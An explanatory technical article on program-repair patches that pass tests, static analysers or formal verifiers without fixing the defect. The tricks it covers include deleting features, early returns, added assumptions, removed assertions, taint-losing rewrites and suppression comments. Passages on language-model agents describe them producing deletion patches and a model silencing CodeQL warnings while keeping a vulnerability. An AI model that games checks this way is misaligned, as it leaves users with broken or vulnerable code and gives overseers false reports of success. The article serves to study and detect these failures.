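# Patches that pass static and formal verification by deleting functionality or weakening checks

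## Why a patch that removes behaviour can pass a verifier

Automated program repair uses software to fix defects in other software. Given a report of a defect, a repair tool proposes a change to the source code and runs a checker on the changed program. The checker may be a test suite, a static analyser or a formal verifier. If the change fails the check, the tool tries another, and once a change passes, the tool submits it as a patch. Some tools find candidate changes by searching through small edits, while many recent ones get them from a language model.

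A repair loop stops when the verifier no longer reports an error, and a patch can achieve this without fixing the defect. Deleting the feature that contains the defect usually removes the error, as does adding a return statement above the faulty line or weakening the property being checked. A plausible patch passes every check required for acceptance, whether or not it is correct. A correct patch removes the defect and keeps the program's intended behaviour.

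In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) called a patch "plausible" if it produced correct outputs on every input in the test suite. The overwhelming majority of the accepted patches they examined were incorrect and equivalent to a single deletion of functionality. The problem persists with language models. *PATCHISLAND* (Kim, Min and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that runs several language-model agents on crashes found by fuzzing, which feeds a program large numbers of generated inputs until one breaks it. The system validates a patch by compiling the patched program, rerunning the input that caused the crash, and running the project's tests. During development, the team saw that some agents quickly produced wrong patches by removing functions or inserting early returns. These patches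 often counted as plausible in projects with few functional tests. Since the system submits the first plausible patch it receives, most submissions would have come from the quick agents, so the team ran the more reliable agents first.

### What a passing verdict certifies

A test suite tries a limited number of inputs, so a bad patch can pass it. Formal tools cover far more inputs, but a bad patch can still pass them because covering more inputs doesn't add requirements to the specification.

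A static analyser examines source code without running it, looking for suspicious patterns or approximating the values that variables can take. A clean report means that no enabled rule matched. Some analysers over-approximate every possible execution, so a clean report from them guarantees that the code is free of the classes of defect they cover, but not of others.

A bounded model checker searches all executions up to a fixed depth for a violation of a stated property. If it finds one, it returns a counterexample with concrete inputs and the path that leads to the failure. If it finds none, the property holds up to that depth, under the query's assumptions and only for the checks that were enabled. *Agentic Model Checking* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language-model agent chooses optional checks for each function, including integer overflow and out-of-bounds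 pointer arithmetic, because enabling every check everywhere would produce too much noise to find the real violations. This is sensible, but it means that "verified" can cover different things for two functions in the same file.

A deductive verifier goes further and looks for a mathematical proof, with no limit on depth. It works from a contract with a precondition, which must hold when the function is called, and a postcondition, which must hold when the function returns. From the contract and any assertions in the code, the verifier derives proof obligations, the claims it has to prove. If it succeeds, every call that meets the precondition and returns also meets the postcondition.

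In the ordinary use of all these tools, the input is the patched program and a specification. The original program does not appear.

### The subset argument

Set theory explains why a patch that removes behaviour can pass a verifier. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) models an execution as an infinite sequence of states, also called a trace. If the program stops, its last state repeats forever. A property is a set of traces, and a program has the property if all its traces belong to the set.

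Most of what security tools check falls under the heading of safety properties. Informally, a safety property rules out some bad event, such as a read beyond the end of an array. Formally, S is a safety property if every trace outside S has a finite beginning that no continuation can rescue:

σ ∉ S ⇒ ∃i ∀β: σᵢβ ∉ S

Here σᵢ is the first i states of σ, and β is any continuation. The out-of-bounds read fits the definition because nothing that happens later can undo it. Alpern and Schneider point out that, under this definition, "a safety property can never require that something happens sometime".

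Let P be a program and P′ a version of it with some executions removed, so traces(P′) ⊆ traces(P). If P satisfies a trace property S, meaning traces(P) ⊆ S, then traces(P′) ⊆ S as well. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) states the general result as "Refinement never invalidates a trace property", where refining a system means keeping only some of its behaviours. Programmers rely on this when they develop a program from a specification in steps, because it lets them settle choices the specification left open without losing what they have already proved.

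A vulnerable program does not satisfy S, so the argument has to start from the correct repair, whose executions all lie in S. Removing any number of these executions leaves only executions in S. The verifier therefore gives the same verdict on the correct repair and on every cut-down version of it, including a program that exits at once.

Adding more properties of the same kind does not help much. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happen. A standard example is guaranteed service, which requires that every request get a response, but a server that accepts no requests satisfies it. A maintainer would like to require that particular executions remain possible, which is a condition on the whole set of executions. Clarkson and Schneider call such a condition a hyperproperty, and they show that some hyperproperties can fail when executions are removed from the set.

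A function has to do something on every input, so a patch usually replaces an execution instead of removing it. An early return of −1 may produce an output that the original never produced, and then traces(P′) is not a subset of traces(P). The argument still holds for memory safety because a memory-safety property does not depend on outputs. Clarkson and Schneider allow each trace to be translated into another before the comparison, and here the translation can keep only the memory accesses. An execution that returns early then becomes the first part of the original's list of accesses. If every access in the original list fell inside an allocated object, so does every access in the shorter one. On an input that used to cause a violation, the list now ends before the bad access.

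This covers only the function itself. Its callers may now receive a value they never received before, and a caller that uses −1 as an index has a new out-of-bounds read. A verifier that analyses the whole program could find that read. A verifier that checks each function separately could find it only if a contract limited the return value.

### Ways to make a triple true

The triple {pre} C {post} means that if pre holds before the code C runs, then post holds when C finishes. *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (Hoare, 1969) introduced the idea with slightly different punctuation. When a verifier reports a genuine defect, it has found a false triple. The repair tool must produce a true one, but it can edit pre, C or post to do so, which gives it more ways to pass the verifier without fixing the defect.

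A patch should fix the program C, but it can also satisfy a triple by deleting what C does. This is often called functionality deletion, meaning a change equivalent to removing code, forcing a branch one way, or inserting an early return or exit. An empty body satisfies any triple whose postcondition already follows from its precondition. A body that never finishes satisfies every triple, because in Hoare's notation the postcondition must hold only "provided that the program successfully terminates". Hoare's own example is a division routine that repeatedly subtracts y from x. He proves, with no precondition, that the quotient q and remainder r satisfy x = r + y × q with r smaller than y. When y is zero, the loop runs forever and the theorem is still true. Hoare calls this theorem a necessary but not sufficient condition for correctness.

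The tool can also leave C unchanged and edit the precondition or postcondition. Hoare's rules of consequence let a prover weaken the postcondition or strengthen the precondition of a proved triple. This is harmless in a proof because the original triple has already been proved, but a repair tool makes the same changes when the original triple is false. In the extreme case, they produce {pre} C {true} and {false} C {post}, which hold in Hoare's sense whatever C does. An assumption restricts the verifier to executions where some condition holds, so at the top of a function it has the effect of a stronger precondition.

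The tool can also turn off the check, in which case the triple is still false but the verifier no longer examines it. Loosening a postcondition, deleting an assertion and disabling a check are all forms of check weakening, in which the verifier stops reporting errors because it has less to check.

### One function, four patches

A very small function is enough to show these moves side by side.

```
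int a[8];               // every element is zero or more

int get(uint8_t i) {
    assert(i < 8);      // for the verifier; compiles to nothing
    return a[i];
}
```

The index i is a byte, so it has 256 possible values. Eight of them are benign inputs, which the original handles without a crash or any other violation. The other 248 are triggering inputs, on which the function reads outside the array. A bounded model checker reports that the assertion can fail and gives a counterexample, say i = 200. Suppose that a repair tool then produces four candidates:

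- Patch A inserts `if (i >= 8) return -1;` above the assertion.
- Patch B inserts `return -1;` above the assertion, with no condition.
- Patch C inserts `assume(i < 8);` above the assertion.
- Patch D deletes the assertion, in a configuration where the verifier's automatic bounds checking is off.

The verifier accepts all four.

| Patch | Why the verifier accepts it | The 8 benign inputs | The other 248 inputs |
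|---|---|---|---|
| A: bounds check | Only values below 8 reach the assertion | Returns a[i] | Returns −1 |
| B: unconditional return | No execution reaches the assertion or the array | Returns −1 | Returns −1 |
| C: added assumption | The verifier considers only values below 8 | Returns a[i] | Reads out of bounds |
| D: assertion and check gone | The verifier has nothing to prove about the index | Returns a[i] | Reads out of bounds |

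Patch A is the repair a maintainer would want, provided callers treat −1 as "no such element", which is safe because no real element is negative. Patch B is memory-safe but useless. Patches C and D compile to the same function as the original, so all 248 bad reads remain. Patch D passes only when automatic bounds checking is off. With it on, the verifier would generate its own obligation at `a[i]` and reject the patch.

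A few ordinary tests would expose these patches. Rerunning the counterexample i = 200 on a build that detects out-of-bounds reads exposes C and D. B can be exposed by a single test that reads the element at index 3, or by comparing the patched function with the original on all eight safe inputs. In a large program, however, nobody may have written a test that uses the deleted feature, and rerunning the input that triggered the bug will not reveal the deletion, because a deleted feature does not crash.

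### Preconditions, assumptions and run-time checks

A legitimate alternative to Patch C would be to put `i < 8` in the function's precondition instead of assuming it in the body. The verifier would accept the body for the same reason as before, but it would also have to prove at each call that the argument is below 8. Verification would then fail for a caller that passes on an unchecked byte from the network. With Patch C's assumption, the verifier takes `i < 8` as true without proof and doesn't check it at any call.

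Sun and colleagues describe a realistic case in which a helper called `read_u32` reads four bytes through a pointer p without checking bounds. Their agent first proposes the precondition that p is not null, and the model checker finds a counterexample where p points to fewer than four readable bytes. The agent then requires four readable bytes, and the proof succeeds. This precondition is legitimate because the two functions that call the helper check the packet length first, so they meet it as long as the buffer length they receive is correct. The proof does not cover outside code that calls the helper directly with a short buffer.

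The same step could just as easily hide a bug. Sun and colleagues observe that a vanished counterexample "carries no information on its own". A tighter precondition may record something that callers already guarantee, or it may exclude states that callers do produce. The model checker returns the same verdict either way because its query doesn't include the callers. Their system therefore uses a solver to check the new clause separately at the call sites it knows about. On an AI-written operating system of about 15,000 lines, this check rejected 95 proposed tightenings over 611 refinement iterations. The system looks for bugs and does not write patches, but a repair agent with permission to edit contracts could also tighten a precondition to exclude states that callers produce, and nothing would stop it without a similar check.

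Deleting an assertion, as Patch D does, raises a different issue, because an assertion is a proof obligation for the verifier and can also be a check in the running program. *Assertions* (Hoare, 2003) describes assertions as Boolean formulas at places in the program text where they will always evaluate to true, and adds that they can serve as the basis of a formal proof. A compiler can also turn the same line into an instruction that halts the program when the formula is false.

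Deleting a proof obligation leaves the compiled program unchanged, though people know less about it. The subset argument fails when a patch removes a run-time check, because inputs that used to stop at the check now continue past it, which adds executions. If the compiler had kept the assertion in `get`, the original program would have halted on the 248 bad inputs, which is a nuisance and perhaps a denial of service, but it would not have read out of bounds. A model checker that reports every reachable assertion failure would still have reported this one. Patch D would then have eliminated the report by turning 248 halts into 248 out-of-bounds reads, creating the vulnerability itself.

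### Vacuous passes

People who verify hardware met a version of this problem long before repair tools did. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) gives the textbook case, a requirement that every request eventually receives an acknowledgement:

AG(req ⇒ AF ack)

AG means "at every point of every execution" and AF means "eventually, whichever way the execution continues". A design that never issues a request therefore satisfies the formula. This pass is vacuous, meaning that the claim holds only because no execution reaches it or satisfies its assumptions. The triple {false} C {post} and an assertion below an unconditional return also pass vacuously.

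Beer and colleagues, who first treated vacuity formally, defined a pass as vacuous if part of the formula could change without affecting the result. As quoted in *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic*, they reported that in their experience typically 20% of specifications pass vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design, and that such passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the environment. "Always" was probably too strong, since *Vacuity in practice*, by Ben-David, Copty and colleagues, cites later studies in which verification engineers did not regard every vacuous pass as a problem. The 20% figure comes from practitioners' experience of first runs on new hardware, so it gives no rate for software patches.

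A vacuous success can be easy to detect. A reviewer can add a claim that is always false, `assert(0)`, at the point of interest and run the verifier again. If it reports success, no execution reaches that point. Sun and colleagues describe this probe as a way to confirm that a tightened contract still admits at least one state, and their system also records a success with zero checked conditions as inconclusive. According to *Bounded Loops* (2026), vacuity checking is now a standard step in commercial model checkers, but the commands and test suites used to decide whether to accept a language-model agent's work have no equivalent.

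Among the four patches to `get`, the probe catches Patch B because the early return makes the assertion unreachable. The zero-conditions rule catches Patch D only if the index assertion was the only thing to check in that query. If another check remains, such as one for integer overflow, the patch still passes. Neither check catches Patch C. Its assumption still allows an execution with i = 3 to reach the probe, as in the properly repaired Patch A, so the pass is not vacuous.

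## GenProg and Kali: deletions that passed the tests

In 2012 the developers of GenProg, a repair tool for C programs, reported that it had fixed 55 of 105 bugs in well-known open-source projects, including the PHP and Python interpreters and the image library libtiff. Two related tools followed. RSRepair's developers reported fixing all 24 bugs they tried, taken from GenProg's 55, and AE's developers reported fixing 54 of the original 105. In a 2015 study, Qi and colleagues downloaded the published patches, applied them, recompiled the programs and compared the outputs with the correct ones. They found no earlier study that had systematically checked whether these patches were correct.

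### How the three tools search

All three tools start with a test suite that has at least one failing test, and look for a change that makes every test pass. GenProg builds its patches by deleting, inserting, and replacing statements. It copies the new statements from elsewhere in the same program without changing their variables. It searches by genetic programming, keeping a population of candidate patches and recombining and mutating the better ones. A candidate's score is the number of tests it passes.

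This score gives the search very little guidance. For most of the 105 defects, the unpatched program fails only one test, so a partial repair scores no better than no patch. Qi and colleagues argue that genetic search can then easily become random search. RSRepair uses random search, and its developers reported that it found patches in fewer trials than GenProg. AE tries all single-edit patches except those that an approximate analysis finds equivalent to one it has already tested.

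Such tools find deletions easily because a deletion needs no new code. A correct repair often needs an expression that appears nowhere in the program. Qi and colleagues cite a study of more than 7,000 human commits in which only 3–17% of the changes could have been built entirely from existing lines of code.

### Tests that checked too little

Many of the reported patches did not produce correct output on the tests they had passed. Qi and colleagues traced this to weak proxies, which are acceptance tests that check an easier property instead of the program's output. In libtiff, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only that the program finished with exit code 0, the usual signal for success, so a patched tool could write the wrong image and still pass. Of GenProg's 155 libtiff patches, 137 gave wrong output on at least one test input.

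The PHP tests had another fault. The script that ran them was itself a PHP program, and GenProg ran it on the patched interpreter, so a candidate patch could change how the script behaved. GenProg then checked only the upper eight bits of the returned status. Those bits are zero when all the tests pass, but also when the patch makes the script exit early with code 0 or when the patched interpreter crashes with a segmentation fault. GenProg's developers had reported repairs for 28 of 44 PHP defects, but only 29 of the PHP patches, covering 5 defects, actually passed the tests.

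All of GenProg's 414 patches had passed every check that GenProg applied, but only 110 are plausible in Qi and colleagues' stricter sense.

| | GenProg | RSRepair | AE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patches analysed | 414 | 120 | 54 |
| Plausible (correct output on every test input) | 110 | 44 | 27 |
| Plausible and equivalent to a single deletion | 104 | 37 | 22 |
| Correct patches | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Defects attempted | 105 | 24 | 105 |
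| Defects with a plausible patch | 18 | 10 | 27 |
| Defects with a correct patch | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Of the 181 plausible patches, 163 (90%) amount to deleting one statement or block, or inserting one return or exit. Some looked far more complicated, and the team had to read each patch in context to see what it did.

For every plausible but incorrect patch they analysed, Qi and colleagues wrote a test that the patched program fails and the developers' corrected version passes, which is stronger evidence than a reader's judgement. Their sample is limited, since they looked at only the first five of RSRepair's 100 runs for each defect, and GenProg's developers had chosen the benchmark. Qi and colleagues expect deletions to pass less often where the tests cover the defective code better.

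A deletion can be correct, and 11 of the 12 correct patches were deletions. The other, an AE patch to PHP's URL parser, copies an existing block of code to a second place.

### What the deletions removed

In the usual case, according to Qi and colleagues, one test exercises a defect in a feature that no other test covers. A tool can then remove the feature, or just its faulty part, without causing any test to fail.

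One of the libtiff defects shows how much harm this can do. The program's check for integer overflow had a mistake in it. Such checks typically guard size calculations. If a program multiplies two numbers from a file to decide how much memory to reserve, and the result is too large for its variable, the value wraps round to a small number. The program then reserves too little memory and may write past the end of it.

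The test suite included a case in which the faulty check fired when it should not have, but no case in which it needed to fire. Either correcting the condition or removing the check would have satisfied the suite, and the tools removed the check. This in effect reopened CVE-2006-2025, a vulnerability from an earlier version of libtiff that lets a remote attacker run arbitrary code. As with the deleted assertion in `get`, removing the run-time check allows executions that it used to stop to continue. Patches for the compiler fbc likewise removed an overly strict check that had been preventing a buffer overflow.

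Other patches removed an ordinary feature. In a longer version of the study, Qi and colleagues also examined the 11 defects from GenProg's first two papers. One was in nullhttpd, a web server, and GenProg's patch for it is equivalent to removing the comparison that recognises the word POST in a request. Browsers use POST requests to submit forms and upload files, and the patched server answers all of them with a "bad request" error. Another defect was in `look`, which searches a sorted file for lines. GenProg's patch is equivalent to replacing a step of the search with `exit(0)`, so the program quits without printing anything. The patch passed because the correct output of every test was empty.

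Nine of those 11 patches simply delete functionality. The two correct ones repair small motivating examples of fewer than 30 lines.

Some deletions are more defensible. Patches for Wireshark and PHP removed instructions that free memory, which typically replaces a memory error with a leak. Qi and colleagues note that human developers often do the same when a memory bug is hard to fix.

In an earlier study, programmers maintained some of GenProg's patches as accurately as human-written patches and with less effort. Qi and colleagues think this is less surprising given that most of the patches are deletions, which contain very little to maintain. The study did not indicate whether the programmers had noticed that the patches were wrong.

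### Kali, a tool that can only delete

If nearly all the accepted patches are deletions, a tool that does nothing else should perform about as well. Qi and colleagues built one and called it Kali. For a given statement it can make three kinds of edit:

- Force a branch, by replacing the condition of an `if` with true or false.
- Insert a return before the statement. In a function that returns a pointer, Kali returns NULL. In one that returns an integer, it tries both 0 and −1.
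- Remove the statement, along with everything nested inside it.

Kali first ranks the statements by how closely they are tied to the failure, placing those that more failing tests execute higher. It breaks ties in favour of statements that fewer passing tests execute, and then in favour of statements that run later in the failing executions. It keeps the top 500 statements and tries all the forced branches first, then all the inserted returns, then all the removals. It accepts the first patch that gives correct output on every test.

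This is a sensible way to find a bug, but it also ranks code higher when few passing tests run it, and deleting that code is least likely to break a test.

Kali found plausible patches for 27 of the 105 defects. For 3 of those, the patch was correct because the right repair was to remove code or force a branch. AE had the same totals, and GenProg found plausible patches for 18 defects and correct ones for 2. Kali had at most 1,700 candidate patches for any defect it patched, while the earlier tools seem to have had tens of thousands. It usually found its patches within tens of minutes. It also searched the whole application, whereas GenProg needs a developer to name the source file to repair.

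The comparison of plausible patches somewhat favors Kali. Kali ran with corrected test scripts, and the team discarded seven of its libtiff patches by hand after inspecting the images. GenProg had stopped at the first patch that passed the faulty scripts, and might have found a plausible one if it had kept going. The difference matters less for correct patches, because the team later reran GenProg with the repaired scripts and found no more correct patches. On this benchmark, the ability to insert and rearrange code gave GenProg no advantage over a tool that could only remove code.

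Qi and colleagues suggest using Kali's patches as clues rather than as repairs, since they often change the same line as the developers' fix. Kali's patch for the libtiff overflow check does this, but merging it would reintroduce the vulnerability.

### Stronger tests and no patches

To see whether better tests would help, Qi and colleagues repaired the PHP harness, made the libtiff scripts compare images or their metadata, and added the new tests that exposed each wrong patch. They then repeated every GenProg run that had produced an incorrect patch, using the same random seed.

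GenProg produced 13 new patches for two defects, one in libtiff and one in the web server lighttpd. All 13 were plausible but incorrect. The team wrote two more tests to expose them and reran GenProg, which then found no patches.

They offer two explanations. GenProg may not have been able to express the correct repairs. SPR, a later tool with a richer set of edits, had correct patches in its search space for 20 of the 105 defects, and only 3 of these were also in GenProg's. Alternatively, GenProg's search may have been too close to random to find a correct patch that was there. In either case, better tests protected the developer from a bad patch but left the bug unrepaired.

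### Replies and a retrospective

GenProg's developers knew of the findings early. Qi and colleagues thank Westley Weimer, one of GenProg's creators, for feedback on a draft, and they cite a personal communication from Claire Le Goues, another creator, that libtiff's developers had written the exit-code scripts. They also understood that the benchmark's developers were fixing the test infrastructure. When the paper was submitted, the tests no longer counted a crashed PHP script as a pass, but the patched interpreter still ran the tests and the libtiff scripts still checked only the exit code.

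Le Goues and others later treated patch quality as a problem of overfitting, a machine learning term for a solution that fits its training examples but fails elsewhere. *Repairing Programs with Semantic Code Search*, by Ke, Stolee, Le Goues and colleagues, evaluates patches on tests withheld from the repair tool. These tests can expose a deletion only if one of them covers the deleted feature.

According to the abstract of a retrospective talk at the ISSTA software-testing conference in June 2025, Qi and colleagues originally meant their 2015 paper to present a new repair algorithm at a different conference, but reviewers' comments led them to make it a study of plausibility and correctness. The abstract draws a lesson about the value of negative results and self-criticism in software engineering research.

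### Banning edits by their form

If bad patches tend to look alike, a repair tool could refuse to make them. Tan, Yoshida and colleagues, in *Anti-patterns in Search-Based Program Repair* (2016), inspected the patches that GenProg and SPR had produced on GenProg's benchmark. They use "plausible" more narrowly than Qi and colleagues, for patches that pass the tests but are not equivalent to the developers' repair. Every such patch had at least one of 14 simple features, and almost none of the correct ones did. Tan and colleagues condensed these features into seven forbidden edits, which they call anti-patterns:

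- deleting a return, an exit call, an assertion, or a call to a function with "error" in its name
- deleting an `if`, a `switch` or a loop
- deleting the only statement in a block
- deleting an assignment to a variable that a later `if` uses
- deleting the update of a loop counter
- inserting a return or a `goto` anywhere but at the end of a block
- inserting a condition that is always true or always false.

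The first rule deals with patches that probably hide an error instead of fixing it, as the survey *Program Repair* (2022) explains. The last two rules cover most of what Kali does when it forces a branch or inserts a return. Tan and colleagues also tried prohibiting deletion, but found that GenProg could get round the ban by inserting early returns that skipped many lines.

The rules made both tools faster. Where GenProg, which ran with AE's search in these experiments, found the same patch with and without them, it found it 1.42 times as fast on average with them, and SPR found it 1.69 times as fast. For 19 defects, GenProg's new patch removed less code than its old one. The effect on correctness was very small:

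| | GenProg | GenProg with rules | SPR | SPR with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defects with a correct patch | 3 | 2 | 12 | 13 |
| Defects with a passing but incorrect patch | 73 | 70 | 59 | 57 |

When a rule blocks one bad patch, the search usually finds another that breaks no rule. One defect was a crash in `findutils`, caused by a statement that read past the end of an array. The developers fixed it by moving the line that advances the array index to after that statement. GenProg originally gutted an unrelated function. With the rules in force, it instead deleted the crashing statement, which none of the seven rules forbids. Tan and colleagues count this as progress because the patch now points to the right place. That makes it a better hint for a developer, but it still removes a statement that the developers' fix keeps.

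The rules stopped SPR from disabling the branch in the libtiff overflow check with a trivial condition, and it offered no other patch. They also stopped it from inserting an early return before an error report in PHP, and it went on to find the correct repair for that defect.

The second rule prevented a correct repair of another PHP defect, one of the two that GenProg had repaired correctly in the 2015 study. The right fix was to delete an obsolete `if`, which the rule forbids, so GenProg produced a wrong patch instead. Tan and colleagues maintain that the rules are not too restrictive, arguing that no valid repair existed in the few cases where a tool produced no patch. That argument leaves out this defect, because GenProg did produce a patch for it, though a wrong one.

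Later tests by others had mixed results. In *Identifying Patch Correctness in Test-Based Program Repair* (2017), the rules rejected only 28 of 139 patches, but 27 of those were incorrect. *Validation of Automatically Generated Patches* (2019) found that the rules dismissed some genuine patches whichever repair technique produced them. In *Anti patterns for Java Automated Program Repair Tools*, adding the rules to a Java version of GenProg cut the number of plausible patches for 14 bugs from 67 to 29, which is an improvement only if the correct patches are among those that remain.

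### Rejecting patches that crash

Another approach is to judge a patch by running the patched program on new inputs. Gao, Mechtaev and Roychoudhury (2019), in *Crash-Avoiding Program Repair*, generate these inputs during the repair and discard a patch if the patched program crashes on any of them. Nobody has to specify the correct output for each input, since a crash is wrong whatever the program was supposed to print.

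The repair tool Fix2Fit first collects all the candidate patches that pass the existing tests. A patch can change the right-hand side of an assignment, change the condition of an `if`, or put a new condition in front of a statement. Fix2Fit then groups the patches that have behaved identically so far and runs a fuzzer to look for inputs that split the groups. When an input separates two patches, the fuzzer tries more variations of it, because similar inputs are likely to separate others. Fix2Fit compiles the program with sanitizers, which turn silent errors such as an out-of-bounds write into crashes.

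Fix2Fit ruled out more patches than two existing fuzzers did on 81 defects from six open-source projects. For the video library FFmpeg, it discarded 61% of the patches in 24 hours, while the other two discarded 52% and 53%. About 96% of the surviving patches caused no crash on any input the three fuzzers generated. This is good evidence, but not proof, that they never crash.

Gao and colleagues' main example, from FFmpeg, shows what this leaves undecided. A decoder checks how much room remains in its output buffer before it writes:

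```
if (remaining_space < width + 3)
    return AVERROR_INVALIDDATA;
```

The 3 should be a 4, because the decoder writes past the end of the buffer when exactly `width + 3` bytes remain. New inputs eliminate many of the 1,807 candidate patches that stop the known crash, but not the one that changes the 3 to a 5. That patch never overflows the buffer, but it returns an error when exactly `width + 4` bytes remain, which is enough room to decode the data. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot reject such patches without knowing the expected output.

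A condition that is always true would also pass, because the decoder would refuse all data that reached this branch and so never crash there. Checking only for crashes therefore does not reject a deletion that removes a feature, as in nullhttpd, but it can reject one that removes a needed run-time check. If the fuzzer found an image that made libtiff's size calculation overflow, a sanitizer would report the bad write and the patch would be rejected.

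For the patches that remain, Gao and colleagues propose asking a developer for the expected output on a few well-chosen inputs. They estimate that five to ten such outputs would raise the share of discarded patches to 93%, which suggests that this method could remove many patches that never crash. However, they did not collect any developer answers, and the estimate assumes that whenever patches produce different outputs for an input, only one of those outputs is correct.

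## Static analysers: fixes that make the warning disappear

GenProg, Kali and Fix2Fit evaluated a patch by running the patched program. Many newer repair tools start from a static analyser's warning instead, and run the analyser again after the change. If the warning is gone, the tool counts the defect as fixed, sometimes after also building the program and running its tests. Rerunning the analyser takes few resources and needs no test for the defect, but, as with a verifier, a patch can pass the check without repairing the defect.

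### Four edits that end a warning

Many security warnings come from taint analysis. The analyser marks data from an untrusted source, such as a field in a web request, as tainted and follows it through the code. It issues a warning if the data can reach a sink, an operation that is dangerous with untrusted input, without first passing through code that the analyser recognises as making it safe. This Python function contains such a flow:

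```
def find_user(request):
    name = request.args["name"]                    # source
    query = "SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'"
    return db.execute(query)                       # sink
```

A visitor who enters `alice` gets Alice's record. One who enters `' OR '1'='1` gets everybody's, because the first quotation mark ends the name early and the rest becomes part of the query. The usual repair passes the name separately from the query text, so that the database never interprets it as SQL:

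```
    return db.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = ?", (name,))
```

The warning ends because the tainted string no longer reaches the query text. Four other edits also end it:

- Replace the last line with `return []`. Without a sink, there is no flow to report.
- Put `return []` at the top of the function. The sink is still in the file, but no execution reaches it. A tool that only matches suspicious patterns may still complain, while one that follows control flow has no path left.
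- Pass `name` through a library function that returns the same text but that the analyser does not follow.
- Add the comment `# nosemgrep` to the last line, which tells the analyser Semgrep to ignore its findings there.

After either of the first two edits, every search returns nothing, and by the subset argument there is nothing for the analyser to flag. After the third or fourth edit, the program behaves exactly as before, and the attacker can still read the whole table. A test that looks up Alice would expose the first two edits, and rerunning the attack would expose the other two. A taint warning normally supplies neither test, because it describes a path through the code rather than an input.

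### Losing the flow

A repair tool can make the third edit by accident, even though it looks like sabotage. Analysers usually rely on hand-written summaries of how each library function passes taint from its arguments to its result, rather than analysing the function's code. CodeQL, the analyser behind GitHub's code scanning, stops tracking taint at any library call without a summary.

Cao, Ding and Xu (2026), in *Preserve the Vulnerability, Break the Alert*, measured how easily an edit can exploit this. They showed a language model the CodeQL warning for each of 172 real flows in JavaScript packages and asked it to rewrite one function in the style of routine maintenance while keeping the vulnerability. The model could not see CodeQL's rules or summaries. With three attempts per flow, it silenced the warning for 26.2% of flows, and the median successful rewrite changed three lines. They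 confirmed by hand that tainted data still reached the sink, but did not build working exploits.

The model was told to keep the flaw, so this rate doesn't measure how often genuine repair attempts fail. The control experiment is more relevant to repair. When the same model refactored the same functions without seeing the warnings, none of its 516 valid rewrites stopped the analyser from reporting the flow. The risk seems to come from seeing the warning while editing, as a repair tool always does.

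Renaming or rearranging variables almost never misled CodeQL. In 64 of the 70 successful rewrites, CodeQL lost track of the data flow inside a library function that it models, because its summary of the function did not cover that flow. Thirty of these rewrites were also within the scope of two other analysers, but 16 of the 30 escaped all three tools.

### Suppression comments

Analysers produce false positives, and developers who have investigated one need suppression comments to stop it from coming back. These comments become a problem when the program that has to clear a warning can also write them.

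Semgrep can be set to ignore suppression comments such as `# nosemgrep`, but tools built on it have to turn that option on. According to *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet* (2026), Cisco's ai-deep-sast does not. It flags `return eval(data)`, which executes whatever text it receives, but not the same line followed by `# nosemgrep`. Its reports neither show the suppression nor count the suppressed findings. A repair loop that used ai-deep-sast as its check would therefore accept the comment as a fix. Another tool, raptor, blocks Semgrep suppressions, although an optional compiler scan in a later version still allows equivalent markers to suppress compiler warnings.

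### CORE and its reviewers

Wadhwa, Pradhan and colleagues (2023), in *Frustrated with Code Quality Issues?*, presented CORE, a Microsoft Research tool whose design assumes that a clean rescan is not enough. CORE works in three stages:

1. A proposer model, GPT-3.5-Turbo, receives the flagged code, the warning and the analyser's published advice on fixing that kind of warning. It writes ten candidate revisions.
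2. The analyser runs on each candidate. CORE discards those that still trigger the check, along with duplicates and code with syntax errors.
3. A ranker model, GPT-4, reads the difference between the original and each surviving candidate and scores it from 0 (strong reject) to 3 (strong accept).

The ranker is instructed to score a revision 0 if it adds or deletes code unrelated to the warning. Deleting comments is allowed, but deleting a print statement is not. CORE does not run the program or its tests, so only the ranker can catch a change in behaviour before the patch reaches the developer. Later systems, including Google DeepMind's repair agent CodeMender, also use a model to judge whether a patch preserves behaviour.

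One of the paper's examples shows why the second stage needs help. A Python class called `PersistentDict` extends the built-in dictionary with two fields, a filename and a transaction setting. CodeQL warns that the class inherits the dictionary's equality test, which ignores the new fields. Some revisions added a test that compared only the new fields and left out the dictionary's contents, which matter more. CodeQL accepted these revisions, even though two dictionaries with different contents would now count as equal if the two fields matched.

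Wadhwa and colleagues sampled 520 Python files, ten for each of 52 CodeQL checks, to find out how many of the revisions that passed CodeQL were good. CORE produced 2,397 passing revisions, covering 453 of the files. Fifteen Python developers who had not written the paper accepted or rejected each revision using the ranker's rubric.

| Ranker's score | Revisions that passed CodeQL | Rejected by reviewers |
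|---|---|---|
| Strong accept | 1,756 | 835 (48%) |
| Weak accept | 228 | 145 (64%) |
| Weak or strong reject | 413 | 341 (83%) |
| All | 2,397 | 1,321 (55%) |

Reviewers rejected more than half of the revisions that had passed the analyser. The ranker's scores were somewhat informative, since reviewers rejected far more of the revisions it scored as rejects than of those it scored as strong accepts. Discarding the ranker's rejects would remove 341 revisions that reviewers rejected, along with 72 that they accepted. Reviewers still rejected nearly half of the strong accepts. Of the files, 87% had at least one revision that passed CodeQL, and 59% had at least one that both the ranker and a reviewer accepted.

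The 1,321 rejections can include revisions that preserved behaviour, because the rubric allowed reviewers to reject a correct fix that also renamed a variable, and Wadhwa and colleagues told them to reject anything they were unsure of. Only one developer labelled each revision, although one of the authors then checked the labels. Many of the 52 checks concern maintainability or readability rather than security. The researchers name "completely deleting the code" as a way to pass the analyser but do not report how often it happened.

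### CodeCureAgent: build, rescan, test

CORE's two models are now several generations old. *CodeCureAgent* (Joos, Bouzenia and Pradel, 2025) reran CORE with a newer model, GPT-4.1 mini, on 1,000 SonarQube warnings from Java projects. CORE produced fixes for 926 of them, but only 676 counted as plausible, which also required the project to build, its tests to pass and no new warnings to appear.

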